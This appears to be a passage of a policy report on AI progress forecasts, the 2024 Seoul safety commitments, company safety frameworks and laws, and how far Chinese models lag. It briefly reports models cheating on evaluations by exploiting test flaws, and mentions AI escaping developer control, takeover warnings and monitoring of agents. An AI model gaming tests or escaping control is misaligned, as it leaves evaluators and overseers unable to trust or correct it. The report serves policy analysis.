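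That slowdown had not appeared by November. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

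### AI 2027 and the longer forecasts

The most closely watched long forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, AI takes over writing software and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, the group assessed its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026).

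| Forecast in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
| The leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | 0 to 2 months between the top American companies |

The group concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would move the events the scenario set in 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The 65% comes from grouping the predictions by subject. If every prediction counts equally, the average is 75% and the median 84%. The group also found an error in a graph it had published with the scenario. METR's 80% horizon had grown at 66% of the pace shown on the faulty graph, but at 104% of the pace in a corrected version of the same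 forecast.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of that rise may be because they no longer counted the mid-2025 benchmarks, which included the miss on SWE-bench. At 75% of the scenario's pace, they expected an "automated coder" in mid-2027. This is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it.

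They pushed back the dates in their personal forecasts during 2025. Then, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought his median forecast for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, instead moved their median date for the first "weakly general AI" later between 2025 and July 2026, to August 2028, even though benchmark scores were rising. This is partly because the question requires a single system to pass several set tests, including a Turing test and learning an old Atari game, and companies have little reason to attempt them all. The median also tends to move later with every month that passes without such a system, because the earliest dates are ruled out. In July 2026, the median date for a more demanding "general AI" was October 2032.

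The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and its superforecasters gave 2047. The institute used a much stricter definition, under which the system must outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. The forecasters were very unsure of these dates. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert put a 25% chance on it arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

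It is too early to fully judge these forecasts. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reviews the predictions in *Situational Awareness*, an influential 2024 essay. It lists the prediction of AGI by 2027 as still open, but marks the prediction of a lasting American lead as wrong because Chinese models were only three to six months behind.

An older forecast shows how one bad assumption can undermine a careful model. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the cost of computing, the money available and the improvement in algorithms to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she nearly predicted the spending on data centres. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between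 a fourfold gain and a gain of more than 240 times. Cotra had admitted that she was least sure of this assumption. She later came third among the 421 forecasters of 2025.

The biggest recent surprise came on 5 November 2026, when METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (Indian Express, 2026) gives the main estimate, which is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected this, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

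Outsiders cannot fully check the result because Anthropic withheld some of the key evidence. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

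### Why measurements of the same progress differ

METR's figures put the 50% time horizon at under four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes posts that treat the chart of these results as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. The growth is real, but its estimated speed depends on where the measurement begins. METR's estimates of the doubling time range from 89 days for models released since 2024 to 207 days when earlier models are included. A shorter window reveals an acceleration sooner, but a few unusual models can sway the result more easily.

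The growth rate is still more reliable than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's timing of human workers. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but a plausible error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error doesn't affect the doubling time because it changes all the horizons in the same proportion. The analysis could not rule out that the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

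Changing the test can also change a model's score. In August 2025, METR gave GPT-5 a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). In January 2026, the same model scored 3 hours 34 minutes on the revised set of tasks.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models moved through the easier range between about 2023 and early 2025, so the chart may exaggerate their progress in those years and understate it since.

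Cheating is a newer problem. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in a test to pass without doing the work, and evaluators have to decide how to count those attempts. METR's June 2026 figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

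In November, OpenAI proposed a different measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure. Perplexity captures only the first stage of training, and most of OpenAI's gains in those years came from later stages. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement.

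Benchmark scores sometimes stay near zero and then rise quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Those figures come from the Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With a different harness, which used memory-management features designed by OpenAI, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day.

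Anyone who judged the danger of sudden progress from the March score would have had almost no warning. But the jump from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months does not mean that AI became 125 times as capable. The online essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. A small improvement in skill can produce a large jump in score if many problems were only just out of reach.

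METR's November update also included tasks whose answers a computer cannot check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can choose a research direction.

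### Eighteen months to build a safeguard

Suppose a team needs 18 months to build a safeguard, such as a system for monitoring AI agents, and starts when the best models can complete eight-hour tasks with a 50% success rate. The table shows what the best models could do when the safeguard is ready, counting 40 hours to a working week.

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Horizon at completion | Growth in 6 months |
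|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 6 times | 1¼ working weeks | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | 23 times | 4½ working weeks | 2.8 times |
| 3.6 months | 32 times | 6½ working weeks | 3.2 times |
| 89 days | 71 times | 14 working weeks | 4.1 times |

If the team plans for a doubling time of 207 days and the true figure is 89, models will pass the limit it designed for after about eight months, ten months before the safeguard is ready. Better forecasts would help, and so would building the safeguard faster. If the team could finish in six months, the horizon at the fastest rate would be only a little over twice as long as at the slowest, instead of 11 times as long.

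Some safeguards remain useful as the horizon grows. A rule that suppliers must screen orders for dangerous DNA might work equally well whether an AI can plan for a day or a month. A monitoring system that depends on people reading everything an agent does would fail much sooner, because there would be far more to read. The calculation is based on smooth growth, so a jump like the one on ARC-AGI-3 could leave a team less time than any row of the table shows.

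### Whether to act on thin evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. According to the report, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. The report recommends no particular policy.

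The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there is more time than the capability charts suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new technology changes the world only as fast as people and institutions adopt it, which has often taken decades. They favour making society more resilient over drastic restrictions, which they think could themselves do harm by concentrating power. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has also remained sceptical, and in September 2026 he disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

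Naam has the most detailed evidence for this side. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap is expected, because real work is messier than a test and because METR measures a task by how long it takes programmers with general skills, while a specialist in the field might finish up to ten times faster.

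Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

But agents that do much worse at real work than on tests can still improve just as quickly at real work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In both months, the rate was about ten points lower on the longer tasks. If it falls by a similar amount again for tasks of 8 to 16 hours, the agents in October could do those about as well as they had done tasks of two to four hours in March. The length of task they could do would then have doubled twice in seven months, which is close to METR's rate. This is a rough estimate, and Naam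 finds much slower growth at the 80% level. Researchers may also have given the agents different kinds of work as they improved.

Slow adoption gives people more time to prevent some harms than others. A slow rollout of diagnostic systems gives hospitals time to find faults in them. It gives much less protection against someone who uses a model to attack a computer network, because the attacker does not need anyone else to adopt it. It also gives little protection against AI that speeds up AI research, because the companies that build the models are among their most eager users. By October, the median OpenAI researcher was using about $2,400 worth of agents' work a day at list prices, 62% more than in September.

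METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) suggests that newer models help with some of this work. In this small pilot, participants tried to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. But the pilot covered a single task with an easily measured result, the kind of work AI does best.

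METR's report on Anthropic persuaded some prominent forecasters that time was short. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, writes that the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier again, and that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, called for a pause and warned that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. He considers superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility but not the most likely outcome, and argues that a good plan must not need more time than that, but must also include a fallback in case events take longer.

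That is sensible advice, and it favours measures that would be useful at any speed, such as better security and outside testing. More burdensome measures are harder to justify while the evidence is limited. A common compromise is an "if-then" commitment, in which a developer promises in advance to take a certain step if its tests reveal a certain capability. This avoids having to predict when the capability will arrive, but it works only if the tests can be trusted. Suppose a company had promised to stop at a time horizon of 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was either 11 or 71 hours, depending on how cheating was counted, so the company could have put the model under or over the limit by choosing the counting method.

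## The Seoul safety commitments of 2024 and what became of them

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies made if-then commitments at a summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul, and four more companies joined later. These Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the widest written promise of responsible development by companies from several countries.

| Country | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
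|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google (including Google DeepMind), IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| China | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The UK government, in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), called the first sixteen signatories "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". But neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, had signed by the end of 2025. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, China also did not join a separate agreement at the summit between 27 other countries and the European Union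 to develop shared risk thresholds.

Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, welcomed the companies' promise but said regulation would have to accompany it. There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. At a summit six months earlier, four developers had agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's new AI safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

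### What the companies promised

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would state which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, required each company to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. Each company also had to explain how it chose these thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close its models were to the thresholds.

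The companies' strongest promise was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They made no exception for when a rival goes ahead. A company that kept its word might therefore have to hold back while a less careful competitor built the same system, which is the worst outcome for a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing companies.

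However, the companies kept a good deal of freedom. Each one writes its own thresholds and consults its home government only "as appropriate", so it can make them high or vague. The text also lets companies change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", if they publish their reasons. Paragraph IV contains the promise not to build an unsafe model, so on a literal reading a company could weaken even that promise without breaking the agreement, as long as it explained why.

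### Who published a framework

Soon after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven published frameworks, including a draft from xAI. NVIDIA published its own in the spring, bringing the total to twelve of the twenty signatories. METR found that six companies had published nothing by December 2025. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

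The next table gives each framework's publication date and its contents as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) described them in December 2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy after that. The third column shows whether the company defines levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards.

| Company | First published | Capability thresholds | Stated condition for halting |
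|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | Pause training if it cannot secure a model against theft; withdraw a released model if its safeguards fall short |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | No release at the "High" level without sufficient safeguards; halt development at "Critical" until it has specified adequate ones |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Yes | Continue only if it judges the risk acceptable |
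| Magic | 2024 | Yes | Delay or pause development "in the worst case" |
| Naver | 2024 | No | No release without effective safeguards |
| Meta | February 2025 | Yes | No release at high risk; stop development at critical risk if it cannot reduce the danger |
| G42 | February 2025 | Yes | Restrict release, or pause development, if it cannot reach the required level of protection |
| Cohere | February 2025 | No | None |
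| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | Pause development and release if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes | No release without appropriate safeguards |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Yes | No release above set failure rates on two tests |
| NVIDIA | Spring 2025 | No | "Mechanisms to pause development when necessary" |
| IBM, Samsung | Related documents only | – | – |
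| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | Nothing by December 2025 | – | – |

METR counted six companies with conditions for halting both development and release: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Even these conditions vary greatly in strength. Microsoft says plainly that it will pause. Google DeepMind lists examples of when it will consider a risk acceptable, but METR quotes nothing about what it will do if the risk is unacceptable. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.

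Precise thresholds can also be lax. xAI's framework contains numbers, which makes it easier to check than most. xAI would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But on MASK, a test of honesty, xAI accepts any rate of dishonesty below 1 in 2.

### How outsiders grade the companies

Publishing a framework satisfies only part of the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall by adopting practices that their peers already use.

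All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and most wrote that they "may consider" important steps, such as pausing, or would take them "as appropriate". Outsiders often cannot tell whether such a company has kept its promise. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored what companies had written rather than what they did, so a careful company with a poorly written framework would score badly.

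The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also assesses companies' conduct. For the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, FLI staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, and FLI averaged their grades. "Existential safety" in the table means a company's plans for keeping control of AI that might threaten humanity.

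| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | Yes | D+ (1.32) | C− | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | D− (0.88) | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− (0.87) | D− | F |
| xAI | Yes | F (0.65) | D | F |
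| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F (0.33) | F | F |

Signing the commitments was a poor predictor of a company's grade from FLI. Alibaba, which did not sign, scored almost the same as Z.ai and better than xAI and Mistral, all of which signed. More than a year after the deadline, neither Z.ai nor Mistral had published a full safety framework. FLI attributes the scores of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own efforts.

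The index has weaknesses. FLI campaigns as well as grades, and its choice of indicators reflects that. Companies get credit for answering FLI's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that FLI organised. The experts choose their own weights and FLI keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the experts disagreed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

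Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing AI (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). One indicator rewards companies for preventing users from training away a model's safeguards, which is extremely hard with open-weight models such as those Mistral publishes. This puts Mistral at a disadvantage, but the danger that users will remove safeguards is real. Publishing open-weight models also does not explain why Mistral has no safety framework, since other companies that publish them, including Meta and NVIDIA, have written one.

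FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cite what competitors do. This is the most important finding for the Seoul promise, and it does not depend on anyone's choice of weights. The four are among the six companies that METR had credited with conditions for halting both development and release. FLI did not grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had created a durable replacement.

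### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 so that it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasons that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous and so reduced what its own safeguards could achieve.

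Whether that reasoning holds depends on the kind of harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careless rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, while OpenAI's has a 1% chance with full safeguards and a 3% chance with reduced ones. If either system could cause a disaster independently, perhaps by escaping its developer's control, reducing OpenAI's safeguards would raise the total risk from 10.9% to 12.7%. Without the rival, the same change would raise it from 1% to 3%. The increase is about two percentage points in both cases, so the rival's carelessness does little to justify the change.

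The argument is much stronger when the danger is misuse. Criminals who want help with a weapon will use whichever capable system is least protected. If that is already the rival's, OpenAI's extra safeguards may do little except inconvenience honest customers. If OpenAI strictly applied the requirement that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, it could lower safeguards in cases like this one but not in most others. But OpenAI makes that judgment itself, probably under commercial pressure and with limited knowledge of its rival's system.

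Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has a looser version for security against theft. It recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability, but lets the company accept a lower level that matches or exceeds the security "applied to other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles". Google has argued that one company's security benefits society much less unless others have it too, which is true if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model elsewhere. But the clause does not define which other models count, and it lets Google match a rival where OpenAI must do better. If every developer adopted the same wording, each could lower its security to that of the least secure comparable model.

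Even before 2026, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them, as Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Still, its main promise was firm. If a model in training became too capable for Anthropic's security, the company would pause the training until its security was good enough.

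Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic would no longer hold back unilaterally unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the stricter safeguards are now recommendations for the industry. In return, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving its safety work. FLI still considers the framework comparatively detailed and credits its commitments to outside audits.

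Anthropic's main reason was the worry that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped when it wrote its first policy, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards without outside help.

Reviewers on the FLI panel complained of a "moving goalpost" and said that such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". FLI wants Anthropic to restore the pledge. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies were now planning to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. His claim is harsher than the written policies warrant, since OpenAI's clause forbids any change that meaningfully raises overall risk. It is fairer as a description of what the policies might permit if companies judged their own cases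 leniently.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains why well-meaning companies might let their safety standards slip. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen damage to rubber seals on earlier shuttle flights. Each safe landing made the damage look more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues see a similar danger in AI companies, which write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. They compare this to Boeing, whose employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how standards slip but not how often that leads to disaster.

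Anthropic's candour may be better than a pledge to pause that it would abandon under pressure, which would give outsiders false comfort. The weakened pledges have not ended all restraint, since both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. But a pledge also affects what rivals expect. Anthropic published the first framework in 2023, and within two years eleven other companies had published their own. Summits and forthcoming laws partly explain this, but Anthropic's example probably helped, and companies can also copy a rival that weakens its pledge. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment tended to copy a rival who had just cut corners.

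Making restraint depend on rivals can be reasonable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop racing because each expects the other to follow if it stops. But the clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind specify when a company may lower its safeguards because a rival has been careless, and none commits the company to raise its safeguards, or to stop, if a rival does. As Mengesha puts it, such a clause relaxes commitments without improving anyone's protection.

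Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, governments and others would file plans for responding to particular emergencies. In experiments on climate cooperation, people who wanted to cooperate gave up when they didn't know where the catastrophic threshold lay, partly because they stopped expecting others to contribute. A registry might help because a company that knew its rivals' plans would have less reason to assume they wouldn't cooperate. To discourage empty promises, companies might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions in their plans were met. Nobody has tried this for AI, and companies may resist it because vague plans leave them more room to bargain.

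### What the law now requires

Parts of the Seoul commitments have become law, though the strongest part has had the least success. The main laws so far are the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53).

| Subject | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A company that signs the Code of Practice must supply one to the EU's AI Office | A large developer must publish one and comply with it |
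| Thresholds | Measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached | The company describes the thresholds it uses |
| Halting | Continue only if the risks are acceptable | Review the risks and safeguards before release or extensive internal use |

The EU's duties apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later. Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

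The Code's rule on halting is the closest legal equivalent of the strongest Seoul promise, and it covers development as well as release. A company still decides which risks are acceptable, but it must define them in measurable terms, and a regulator can question its decision, which no one could do under the Seoul commitments.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a company to follow its own framework but lets the company decide how strict that framework is. If the framework allows weaker safeguards when a rival releases an unsafe system, the company can weaken them without breaking the law. It can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Stelling and colleagues point out that fines go up to $1 million per violation, but what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million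 in less than half an hour, so the publicity may hurt more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law. Together these laws have made the promise to publish a framework a legal obligation for the largest American companies, but they have done much less to stop a company from building a model whose risks it cannot control.

These laws also leave out several kinds of developer. California requires a company to publish a framework only if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so a small company with a very capable model is exempt. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, including Chinese ones, but not a developer that serves only customers elsewhere. It also exempts AI built exclusively for military or national security purposes,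 so it would not cover a secret government programme. The Act does cover open-weight models that pose systemic risk if their developers offer them in Europe. But it is hard to collect a fine from a foreign company with no European business, and people around the world may have copied the model by the time a regulator acts.

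## DeepSeek and the evidence on Chinese developers

American companies and officials who warn that a less careful rival will go ahead anyway usually have China in mind. The best-known Chinese developer is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund. Outsiders have tested its models many times, so it is a good test of whether Chinese developers are as close behind and as careless as people abroad often assume.

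### From R1 to V4

Until 2025, many American commentators thought China was years behind in AI, partly because the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it for free. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had expected.

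DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had released a month earlier. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training V3 took about a sixth of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. Yet V3 scored 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, compared with 126 for GPT-4. But GPT-4 was almost two years old when V3 came out, and other developers had also found ways to train models with less computing power. The widely quoted cost of less than $6 million covered only V3's final training run, not staff, earlier experiments or the purchase of chips.

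V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, caused much less excitement. Trivium China's *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) said that it clearly lagged behind the leading American models and might not beat its Chinese rivals, though it was better suited to Chinese chips. In December 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, had found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI also noted that more Chinese companies were reaching the frontier of open-weight models. An agreement that covered only DeepSeek would therefore miss several developers of similar ability.

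### How far behind the Chinese models are

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, puts V4's reasoning about three to six months behind the best models. *DeepSeek V4*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, says the gap felt wider.

Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and identified the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. Nearly all the strongest open-weight models in 2026 have been Chinese, so the gap is also a rough measure of Chinese progress.

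That figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random selections of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average gap rose to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

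Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can lower the scores, making the gap look larger than it is.

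CAISI (2026) avoided that problem by running V4 itself and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields, which it had chosen before seeing any results, and estimated that V4 was about eight months behind. CAISI treated the models like students sitting an exam. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1/(1 + *e*^−(θ − δ)),

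and CAISI looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results. On its scale, V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private programming test, and 46% to 79% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's report had left out both of these tests. On the benchmarks the report did include, V4 looked about as good as models released only two months earlier.

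Hacking is a more direct concern. The main estimate comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and V4 matched one released five months earlier.

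The open-weight models did worse on a longer exercise, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. UK AISI regards this as weaker evidence because the exercise used only a few simulated networks.

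Later in July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

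| Estimate by | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4's reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, all subjects | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 on short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
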